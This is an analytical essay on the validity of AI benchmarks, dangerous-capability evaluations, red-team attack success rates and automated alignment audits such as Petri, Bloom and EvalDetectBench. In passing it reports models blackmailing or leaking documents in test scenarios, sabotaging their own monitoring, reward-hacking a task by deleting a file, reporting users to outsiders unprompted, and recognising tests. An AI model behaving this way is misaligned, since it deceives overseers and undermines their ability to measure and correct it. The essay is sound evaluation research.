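This is good evidence that scores can rise steeply without an adversary model. It does not show how much selection contributed to the rise on Humanity's Last Exam, because the tests measure different things and the scores cover different months. It also does not prove that general ability rose as fast as the scores, since developers pay close attention to well-known tests and may train their models on similar tasks.

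Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. A chart that compared a March score from the standard harness with a September score from the other would include 37 points of apparent progress that came from the change of harness.

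### Reading the curve

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same exam. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) has a title that suggests a pass mark, but the exam has none. Live Science's headline suggests that a very high score might be a first sign of artificial general intelligence. Phan and colleagues claim only that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, and say it would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own.

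Forecasters also have to specify the question set and the testing conditions. In the same paper, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025. On the full set without tools, the best score in Scale AI's table was still below 50% in May 2026. But the forecast did not say whether scores achieved with tools counted, and deep research had shown early on how much tools could add.

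A forecaster can reasonably use the date on which models first pass a given score on a fixed set of questions, and check whether scores on other tests rise similarly at about the same time. Extrapolating the trend to 100% is riskier. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, so scores may level off well before 100% even if models keep improving.

A low score on a new version would be just as easy to misread. If the organisers ran their original filter again with today's best models, those models would score near zero on the new questions, although they are far more capable than the models of 2024. The organisers plan to add new questions to a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. If they filter those questions against newer models, a model's score could fall from one update to the next even though the model had not changed.

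For this reason, a score needs the date of the test and the names of the models its questions were selected against. The date matters even when the questions stay the same. The Taiwan test's stated range of scores described the field for only about six weeks. A full label for the May 2026 result would be "46.4%, full set, no tools, 1 May 2026; questions selected mainly in late 2024 against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1".

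## Dangerous-capability tests filtered against models

Someone following scores over time needs only a test's date and the names of its adversary models, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs more information. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. They check for this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

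If such a test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. On the other hand, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test can lead to needless restrictions and make people stop trusting the results.

### Why a low score cannot show that a capability is absent

The argument against using filtered sets for this purpose goes as follows.

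1. A capability threshold is an absolute standard. Whether a model meets it depends on what that model can do.
2. A test score shows whether a model meets the standard only if the items stand in a known relation to the task that people fear.
3. Filtering against a model breaks that relation. The score then depends on which model the builder used as the adversary, and on how many of its mistakes the tested model shares.
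4. A low score on a filtered set therefore cannot show that the model lacks the capability.

Published thresholds fit this description. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, defines High capability in cybersecurity as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Gekker and colleagues use a simpler example, in which a model crosses the threshold if it succeeds at a certain kind of damaging network intrusion 10% of the time.

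The items may be a random sample of the problems that come up in the feared task, or they may be its successive stages. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, favours stages, because the results can then be combined to estimate whether a model could get through the whole pathway to harm. Gekker and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people can easily understand how a test's difficulty relates to the threshold. They also warn that changing a set of tests in response to a model's performance can make the set inconsistent or unreliable.

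Suppose a developer has 1,000 practice problems that experts consider a fair sample of the hardest parts of a dangerous project. The experts advise that a model that can solve half of them could seriously help with the project, so the developer sets a threshold of 50%. Model A, from the earlier thousand-item example, solves 70%, well above the threshold. If the developer instead tests the same model on only the roughly 300 problems it failed the first time, it scores about 17%, and the developer concludes that it can delay the safeguards.

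A random sample would have supported that kind of conclusion. If a model fails all 300 items in a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that it would succeed on no more than about 1% of the population. Model A also failed all of its 300 items on the first run, but it can solve 70% of the pool.

Lowering the pass mark does not solve the problem. The mark on the filtered set would have to be 17% or less to catch model A, but if each problem has four options, a harmless program that guesses at random would score 25% and be flagged as dangerous too.

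Replacing the pass mark with an expert's score fails too. An expert who solves 60% of the pool, and whose mistakes are unrelated to A's, would also score 60% on the filtered set. The developer would report that experts do more than three times as well as the model, even though the model does better than the expert on the full pool.

### When a high score is still evidence

Filtered tests are probably still useful as alarms, because a model that does well on items that another strong model failed is presumably capable.

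Language models usually share some mistakes with the adversary, so a filtered score usually understates a model's accuracy on the full pool. If the pass mark is 50% and model B scores 60% on the questions that adversary A got wrong, B's accuracy on the full pool is probably at least 60%, so the developer should treat B as over the mark.

The exception is a model that does worse on the items A got right than on the items A failed. Suppose a developer trains a specialised model on material that A never saw, and it solves 60% of A's 300 failures but only 40% of the other 700 problems. It solves 460 of the 1,000 problems overall, so it passes on the filtered set but would fail on the full pool. Such models are probably rare, but nobody can tell whether a given model is one of them without the removed items.

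A high score also has to come from the skill being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which a model had to produce output that matched a certain file. The model deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. They also cite a hacking challenge that a model passed by writing out the contents of a file it had never opened, evidently because the challenge was in its training data.

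Even a real success on a filtered set is only as strong as evidence of danger as a success on the original pool. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They argue that a poor result on the usual benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous because the benchmarks leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard. On a filtered set, a good result is just as ambiguous, and a poor result is no longer a good sign that the model adds little risk.

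### Comparing a new model with an accepted one

A developer may want to make the weaker claim that its new model is no more capable than one already judged acceptable. Gekker and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk, the increase in risk over what is already available. Because the claim is relative, a filtered set might seem good enough to support it.

The answer depends on how each of the two models is related to the adversary. The table gives two invented cases, both using the items that model A failed.

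| Old model | New model | Accuracy on the pool, old and new | Score on A's failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | Errors unrelated to A's | 70%, 65% | 17%, 65% |
| Errors unrelated to A's | Close relative of A | 60%, 75% | 60%, 27% |

In the first case, the accepted model was the adversary, so the new model looks far more capable when it is really a little weaker. The developer adds unnecessary safeguards or holds back a harmless release. After a few such false alarms, the developer will learn to attribute them to the filtering, and could then dismiss a real alarm for the same reason when a new model is more capable.

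The second case is more dangerous. The new model is 15 points better on the pool, but its score on the filtered test is less than half the old model's because it gets most of the questions A missed wrong too. The new model and A are both right on the same 67% of the pool. The developer would conclude that the new model is clearly no more capable, and release it.

This combination could easily arise if a developer filtered a test against its own latest model, trained that model further, and compared the result with a rival's older product. The AFLite experiment showed that a tested model's relation to the model used for filtering can change a ranking. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities. Filtering a test against its own model would be an easy way for a company to do this without falsifying any result.

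The comparison is more reliable if neither model is closely related to the adversary and the builder used neither model's answers. Even then, it still depends on the earlier decision that the old model was acceptable. If that decision also rested on a filtered test, the decision about the new model has no better basis. Small gains can also accumulate across releases. If five releases each gain three points, a difference small enough to dismiss as noise, the total gain is 15 points, which would not be visible in any single comparison.

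### What a lower bound concedes

Developers often describe their results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.4 test results this way because better prompting, further training or longer attempts might bring out abilities the tests missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes safety evaluations in general as lower bounds, since testers cannot always get a model to show everything it can do.

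Describing the score as a lower bound is honest, but it doesn't justify postponing safeguards. For that, a developer needs an upper bound that shows the model is below the pass mark. If 17% is a lower bound, the true figure could be 20% or 90%, which fall on either side of a 50% pass mark.

A score is usually called a lower bound because the model might have scored higher with better prompting. That reason is also unrelated to how the builder chose the items. Better prompting would not close the gap between 17% and 70%, because model A produces both scores with the same prompt and effort.

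Refusals can hide a capability completely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that the company's released models scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological risk, while experts scored roughly 20%. The models scored zero because they always refused. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to test both the version of each model that the public will use and one that does not refuse.

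OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.4 show both ways of treating a lower bound. In cybersecurity, the company was not certain that the model had High capability, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. In 2025, Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. A developer that reasons this way needs only a test that could give it reason for concern.

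For AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI says that its test results rule out High capability in GPT-5.4. It defines High capability in this area as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. One of the three tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems from the company's own research, each of which took a team more than a day to solve. The best score by any model was 8.33%.

The problems in that test had each stumped a team of people for at least a day, though they weren't selected based on any model's failures. A good engineer working alone might also solve very few of them. OpenAI gives no score for such an engineer, so 8.33% is weak evidence that a model falls short of one. The conclusion has to rest mostly on the other two tests, which use ordinary code changes and data-science competitions.

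### How the builders of two widely used tests chose their items

The argument so far applies only to tests that builders have filtered against a model, so it matters how builders choose their items. Ho and Berg found that companies' biological evaluations most often used three public benchmarks: the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and parts of LAB-Bench.

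SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the questions were selected. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322.

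SecureBio filtered its questions against human test-takers, but it mentions no step in which it removed a question because a model had answered it. Filtering against people suits the purpose of the test, since a question that a novice can answer with a search engine is little use for measuring what a model would add. It also means that a score is the share of hard-to-look-up problems answered correctly, and that a non-expert's score on the final set would be misleadingly low.

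Experts averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions they had in common. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had measured, and beat every expert, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

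Filtering the questions against o3 could have hidden this result. If SecureBio had kept only the questions that o3 failed, about 181 of the 322, o3's recorded score would have been zero. The experts would still have scored about 22%, if their mistakes were unrelated to o3's. The published finding would then have been that experts easily beat the best model, even though neither group's answers had changed.

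Even without a filter, 52% is not a direct measure of danger. SecureBio left out some material it judged too hazardous, and it says the test doesn't measure hazardousness as such. Each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with that answer, so the ceiling may be below 100%.

WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and consultants first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote multiple-choice questions about the background knowledge involved. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the builders removed anything sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions. The paper's main account of this process does not include testing questions on a model.

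Removing the sensitive questions could have distorted the scores, because the most dangerous knowledge might be the hardest. To check this, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 of the biology questions they had removed. Each model was about as accurate on these as on the published questions.

They conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use that knowledge. The conclusion about low scores is reasonable if the test's questions were not chosen because a model got them wrong. It is weaker for a model that a developer has trained to do badly on the subject. Li and colleagues did this with unlearning, a method meant to delete knowledge from a model. It lowered one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026),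 a review of the field, warns that such a drop does not show that the hazardous capability is completely gone.

### What replaced the saturated tests

Builders face more pressure to filter a test against models as models approach its maximum score. Ho and Berg judged in 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, and a SecureBio researcher in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* calls many biology evaluations "pretty much saturated". Builders have mostly responded by making the tasks harder without relying on a particular model's mistakes.

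LAB-Bench is a set of biology research tasks, such as reading figures, searching the literature and finding errors in laboratory instructions. Its builders designed it to measure usefulness in research, not danger. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has more than 1,900 tasks. It uses open answers instead of multiple choice, and the model must often find the right paper or file itself. Experts wrote and reviewed most of the tasks, and programs generated others from templates. The paper describes no filtering against models.

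Accuracy on the new version was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic format. A model that had passed a 60% mark on the old test could therefore score below 60% on the new one without having changed. Any replacement test needs its own pass mark or expert baseline, whether or not the builder filtered it against models.

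OpenAI has made similar changes to its own tests. It turned 108 of LAB-Bench's questions about faulty laboratory instructions into open-ended questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. For another test, TroubleshootingBench, it asked scientists to write down 52 procedures they had used, with three questions about each. In cybersecurity, it used to report results on high-school, college and professional hacking challenges, but now reports only results from the professional ones because models have improved.

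Dropping the easier challenges is a mild form of selection in response to models. An in-house expert assigns each challenge a level, and OpenAI dropped whole levels, so the score still measures performance on professional-level challenges. If OpenAI had instead dropped the individual challenges that GPT-5.4 solved, the score would cover only challenges that GPT-5.4 had failed.

SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts possess. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it, and several earlier OpenAI models scored higher on the questions they did not refuse.

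The Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 report test whether a model produces content that OpenAI forbids, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, to replace an earlier set that had become relatively saturated. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The same warning would apply if a company rebuilt a saturated biology test in this way.

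The table summarises the selection rules. "None described" means that the builder's account mentions no model whose answers decided which items stayed.

| Test | How builders chose the items | Models used in selection | What a score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert-written and reviewed; removed if non-experts could answer with a web search | None described | Share of hard-to-search laboratory problems; comparison with experts |
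| WMDP | Based on threat models; checked by experts; sensitive items removed | None described | Share of relevant background knowledge |
| LABBench2 | Expert-written or made from templates, then reviewed | None described | Share of these research tasks, in this format |
| TroubleshootingBench | Procedures that scientists had used, with errors added | None described | Comparison with 12 experts |
| Professional hacking challenges | Public challenges at a level set by an expert; easier levels dropped | General progress of models, not answers to single items | Success at isolated professional-level skills |
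| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Problems that took a team over a day | None described | Success on unusually hard research problems |
| Production Benchmarks (forbidden content) | Cases that existing models handled badly | Earlier OpenAI models | Comparison between models only |

None of the dangerous-capability tests in the table has a documented filter against a model's answers, so the specific fault in the argument above does not apply to their low scores. But Ho and Berg found that companies say little about most of their unpublished evaluations, sometimes to avoid spreading hazardous information. A company could disclose whether it had removed items that a model got right, and name the model, without revealing any items.

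### A simulated attack with a meaning of its own

Some tests avoid the sampling problem because each task is a complete example of what people fear. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated attack on a computer network that takes 32 steps. A model that completes all 32 has carried out the whole attack on that network, regardless of how other models perform.

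Partial results are also informative because the steps come in order. A model that completes 20 of the 32 steps has shown how far it can get without help, but not that it has 20/32 of the ability, since some steps may be much harder than others. If a builder kept only the steps at which the model failed, the score would no longer show how far it got.

OpenAI's network simulations consist of 15 scenarios, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. If OpenAI filtered out the 11 that GPT-5.4 passed, GPT-5.4's score would fall from 73% to 0%, and readers would not learn that it can complete them.

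An unreliable model can pass, since one that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16. Practice networks can be easier than real ones. OpenAI says its scenarios lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and contain fewer distractions than a network people have been using.

For these reasons, OpenAI regards excellent results on all three of its cybersecurity tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Calling them necessary is harder to justify. It implies that a model that does poorly on any one test lacks High capability, and a result that OpenAI calls a lower bound cannot show that.

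## Scenarios generated against the model under test

Besides testing capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, developers test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or helps with fraud. Building a capability test from the model's failures lowers its score. For a behaviour test, however, evaluators search for cases where the model does something unwanted and count them, so the resulting rate usually overestimates how often the model ordinarily behaves that way.

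In the earlier example, a program needed six requests to make an office assistant double-book a room. If the developer tests the assistant on saved requests like the sixth, it will double-book rooms most of the time, even if it handles almost all ordinary bookings correctly. Reporting a failure rate of one in six would also be misleading, because the program used each reply to make the next request harder.

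### Whether it can happen and how often

One case is enough to show that a model can do something, provided the scenario is a fair test of the behaviour and the model did what the evaluator says it did. To show how often the model does it, the evaluator needs a stated population of scenarios and a random sample from it.

Suppose a share *p* of the scenarios in some population triggers a behaviour, and an evaluator tries *n* of them, drawn independently. The chance of finding at least one case is:

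1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one scenario in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a search of 50,000 scenarios has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one case. The table gives the chance for the same search at other rates.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 50,000 | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.05 |

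Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 50,000 scenarios and it misbehaves in five. The evaluator can estimate that the model misbehaves about once in 10,000 scenarios, but only if they drew the scenarios at random and kept a record of all of them. If they report only that the search found a case, readers can't tell this model from one that misbehaves once in 1,000 scenarios. If they publish the five scenarios as a test, the model will misbehave on most or all of them.

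### When two rates can be compared

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Testers often summarise the results as an attack success rate, which readers then use to decide which model is safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must estimate them accurately.

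The first condition often fails because an attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests on a list that the model eventually complied with, not the share of attempts that succeeded. More attempts at each request therefore raise the rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed.

A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising one. For the second, they scored a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the figures cannot show which method is more effective.

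The same thing can happen when a developer compares models. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success on either model, and the developer makes one attempt per request on its own model and 100 on a rival's, the reported rates will be 1% and 63%.

Even when two models get the same number of attempts, how they compare can depend on that number. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any of the 100 on each attempt. With one attempt per request, both score 20% on average. With 50 attempts, if a request counts when the model complies at least once, the first model still scores 20% but the second scores almost 100%.

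Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. When they made its responses more random, the average success rate per attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose. The average rate is more informative about someone who asks once, but a developer worried about persistent attackers needs the share of requests that succeed at least once.

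The second condition, accurate measurement, depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attack worked. If the true rate is α, the measured rate is on average:

(share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In an example from the paper, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one model and misses more real successes on the other. This can happen in practice, since two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for a harmful one.

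False alarms are especially damaging when the behaviour is rare. In the search of 50,000 scenarios with five real cases, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will produce about 500 false alarms. The measured rate will be about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. So someone has to read the flagged cases even to show that the behaviour can happen at all.

The requests must also be valid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one test. Complying with only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The test counts an answer to a harmless request as a successful attack, even though the model did nothing wrong.

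An evaluator can compare models fairly in two ways. The first is to run them all on the same scenarios, provided nobody tuned those scenarios to only one of them. The second is to search for failures in each model separately, with equal effort and skill. Testing model B on the scenarios that model A failed has the same bias as using a filtered set, and usually makes A look worse than it should.

### AutoBencher

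Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, describe a program that searches for topics on which models do badly. It works as follows.

1. A language model called the evaluator proposes several topics, such as important events of the Second World War.
2. The evaluator writes a small set of questions on each topic. It can consult reference material, such as Wikipedia articles, that the tested models do not see.
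3. A candidate model answers the questions, and the program records its accuracy on each topic.
4. The evaluator reads this record and proposes new topics that are likely to be harder.
5. After several rounds, the program scores every topic using all the tested models, picks the topic with the highest score and generates a larger set of questions on it.

A topic's score in the last step combines how many questions the best model gets wrong, how far apart the models' accuracies are, and what Li and colleagues call novelty. Novelty is high when the models' ranking on the topic differs from the ranking that older tests predict.

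AutoBencher looks for topics that change the ranking of models, whereas most builders who select hard items hope to preserve it. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, an approach to mass production, while a small model called OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to second. If the questions are sound, these results are useful information about the models' knowledge of Fordism, but they are poor evidence that OpenChat-3.5 is better at economics, because the program considered up to 40 topics in each field and favoured those that changed the order.

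The questions mostly seem sound. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of them, close to the 1–5% usual for tests written by people. The larger final set also reduces the effect of luck on individual questions, but it can't remove the effect of which topics were chosen.

In the safety setting, the evaluator proposes categories of harmful request, and the program looks for those that models most often fail to refuse. The tested models complied with 38% of the resulting requests on average, compared with 28% of those in HarmBench and 8% of those in XSTest, two existing safety tests. People who checked AutoBencher's requests judged 98.4% of them harmful, so the search found real weaknesses.

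The 38% comes from a program whose search was designed to make this number as large as possible, and a longer search would probably have raised it without any change in the models. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the share of harmful requests from real users that these models would answer. The ten-point gap over HarmBench measures how well the search worked.

### Automated audits with Petri and Bloom

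Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that tests models in long simulated conversations. A researcher writes a short brief, called a seed instruction. One seed has the tool pose as a partner in an investment firm and let the tested model discover that new instructions will soon make it favour risky investments. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and simulates any files or software. The auditor adapts to the tested model's replies and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, including deception of the user.

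In a pilot study, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. It says the overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because many seeds are not designed to bring out the behaviour a given score measures. It says relative scores are generally informative.

An average over many seeds can therefore be too low as easily as too high. Suppose 11 of the 111 seeds give a model a chance to sabotage its own monitoring, and it does so every time, for a rate of about 10%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. If none of the new ones involved monitoring, the same model's rate would fall to about 6%. In discussing its new results, Anthropic calls the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary".

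Comparisons between models are better supported than absolute scores, because every model was tested on the same 181 seeds, once with each of two auditors, and three judges from different companies scored every transcript. But the auditor adapts to each model, so the conversations differ, and the process is closer to a separate search for each model with equal effort than to a fixed test.

An auditor may put equal effort into testing each model but still be better at finding problems in some than in others. In the pilot, GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at finding problems in Claude Sonnet models. As a judge, it rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Averaging over auditors and judges from several companies reduces these biases but may not remove them.

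The seeds may also be biased towards the weaknesses of the models used to test them. Anthropic suggests trying drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily, to check that a seed can bring out the behaviour at all. Anthropic does not report how large any such bias is.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting seeds and adding a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models recognised the test.

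Most measured rates of misbehaviour barely changed in the more realistic scenarios, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because these scenarios introduced opportunities for bad behaviour later and less conspicuously, so some models missed them. The measured rate depends on how obvious the builder makes the opportunity, and nobody can set that correctly without knowing how such opportunities arise in real use.

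Petri is better suited to showing what changes a model's behaviour, because comparing scenarios doesn't require an estimate of how often a model meets them. Anthropic used it to give models evidence of wrongdoing at fictional companies, varying one feature of the scenario at a time. Models were less likely to report the wrongdoing to outsiders when the company's leaders appeared uninvolved. They sometimes reported even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

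According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers can compare a model's scores with its predecessor's if Anthropic ran both models with the same seeds, auditors and judges, but they cannot compare a score from the 111-seed version with one from the 181-seed version.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a narrower companion tool to Petri. A researcher specifies one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios meant to bring it out and measures how often and how severely it occurs. Every scenario is relevant to that behaviour, which removes the main reason Petri's averages are hard to interpret. The measured frequency still applies only to these scenarios. If a model misbehaves in 30% of them, and one real conversation in 100,000 resembles them, such situations would lead to misbehaviour in about three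 in a million real conversations.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. Its first author, Samuel Bowman, had in 2021 called absolute scores on adversarial test sets meaningless as measures of capability.

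He and his colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rates of bad behaviour. They used an automated auditor like Petri's with a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 seeds, and say the absolute values are not meaningful because they depend so much on what the auditor looked for. But clear differences between models generally reflected noticeable differences in behaviour. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than o3 did.

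The models received the same seeds, but their test conditions differed. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and the software handled tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues do not think this changes their findings on misuse or flattery much, but it makes results from scenarios that rely heavily on tools harder to interpret.

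Anthropic also used a few scenarios in which a model could choose to blackmail someone or leak documents. Its researchers had designed these around Claude's known problems, which should make Claude look worse than it would in a neutral test. GPT-4.1 still misbehaved about as often as the Claude Sonnet models. As with SimpleQA, knowing the direction of the bias helps interpret the result, since GPT-4.1 might well have misbehaved more often than Claude in scenarios that were not designed around Claude.

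The o3 and o4-mini models blackmailed in 9% and 1% of samples, but these figures are not comparable with those for the other models because Anthropic had to modify the scenarios to run these two. Some models also avoided the intended misbehaviour but did something else harmful, which the usual measure did not count. Bowman and colleagues think these tests work best as "existence proofs" that the models will do such things under certain prompts.

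One of the tests in OpenAI (2025) had the opposite bias. It checks whether a user can talk a model out of an instruction from the system's operator. Human testers had found conversations that worked against particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed the user's side word for word on other models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3.

OpenAI says this was to be expected because the examples were aimed at its own models, and that the comparison is not strictly like for like because other models may have weaknesses the test does not cover. Claude may be better at this, and it also did well on a related test of keeping a secret phrase, but the replayed conversations are weak evidence that it is better. A fairer test would have people spend as much time attacking Claude as they spent on OpenAI's models, then run every model on both sets of conversations.

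Grading also affected the results. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to attack, the Claude models performed as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader.

OpenAI adds that it keeps making its tests harder and moves on from any test that models pass perfectly, so the results do not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. Trends in these failure rates can therefore hide progress. The same could happen with Humanity's Last Exam if its organisers kept filtering new questions against newer models.

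### EvalDetectBench and the use of held-out data

An evaluator can fit a test to each model and still compare the models fairly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It shows the model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, the model answers a question, called a probe, such as whether the user had a practical need or was trying to measure the model's performance.

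Different models respond best to different probes, so for each model the researchers take a fifth of the transcripts, try every combination of up to five probes from a list of 20, and keep the combination that most accurately separates tests from real use. Because there are 21,699 combinations, the best one's accuracy is probably partly due to luck.

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of luck in a different setting. It found that choosing the best of 21 models for each question, based on ten or fewer runs, could inflate the estimate of achievable accuracy by up to 8.7%.

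The remedy is to check the winning combination on held-out transcripts, meaning ones that weren't used to choose it. Li and colleagues did this for four models. They report AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On held-out transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91, Claude Opus 4.6 0.90 and GPT-5.1 0.82.

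An earlier benchmark chose five probes for their performance on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. This understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08, but for GPT-5.4 the five probes worked about as well as probes chosen for it. Comparing models with those five probes would partly measure how well the probes suited each model. EvalDetectBench avoids this by running the same search over the same 20 probes for every model.

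The main results cover 12 models, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89. They use all the transcripts, apparently including the 20% that the researchers used to choose the probes, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on how often a model would notice a test without being asked, since a model that cannot recognize a test when asked directly is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Better probes might also reveal more of the model's ability to recognize tests, so the result is not an upper bound on that ability.

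The score also depends on the choice of real-use transcripts, which come from public sources and probably do not match any company's actual traffic. In a separate experiment with six models, which model had produced a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. According to the paper, this can change the ranking. Even with well-chosen probes, a score of 0.89 applies only to this mixture of transcripts.

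### Worst cases and failed searches

People who build such tests can reply that safety depends on the worst case, so it does not matter that the rate is unrepresentative. Dynabench makes a similar argument about ordinary language tasks, but the argument is stronger for safety. If a model will help plan an attack under some realistic conditions, its developer needs to know, even if those conditions are rare. One valid case may be enough to justify a safeguard, without an estimate of how often such cases occur.

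That defence supports claims that something can happen. When a long search finds nothing, developers also want to conclude that the model is safe, but for that they need to know what the search covered.

If an evaluator draws 50,000 scenarios at random from a stated population and finds no case of some behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about one in 16,700 scenarios in that population. This bound is weak for a popular product, because at that rate a million similar conversations a day would produce about 60 cases daily.

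An adaptive search gives no such bound. Each scenario depends on the replies to earlier ones, so 50,000 attempts may all be variations on a few ideas. If the auditor never writes to the model in Turkish, for example, a model that always misbehaves in Turkish will pass. Repeating the search with the same auditor may not help, because it is likely to miss the same things.

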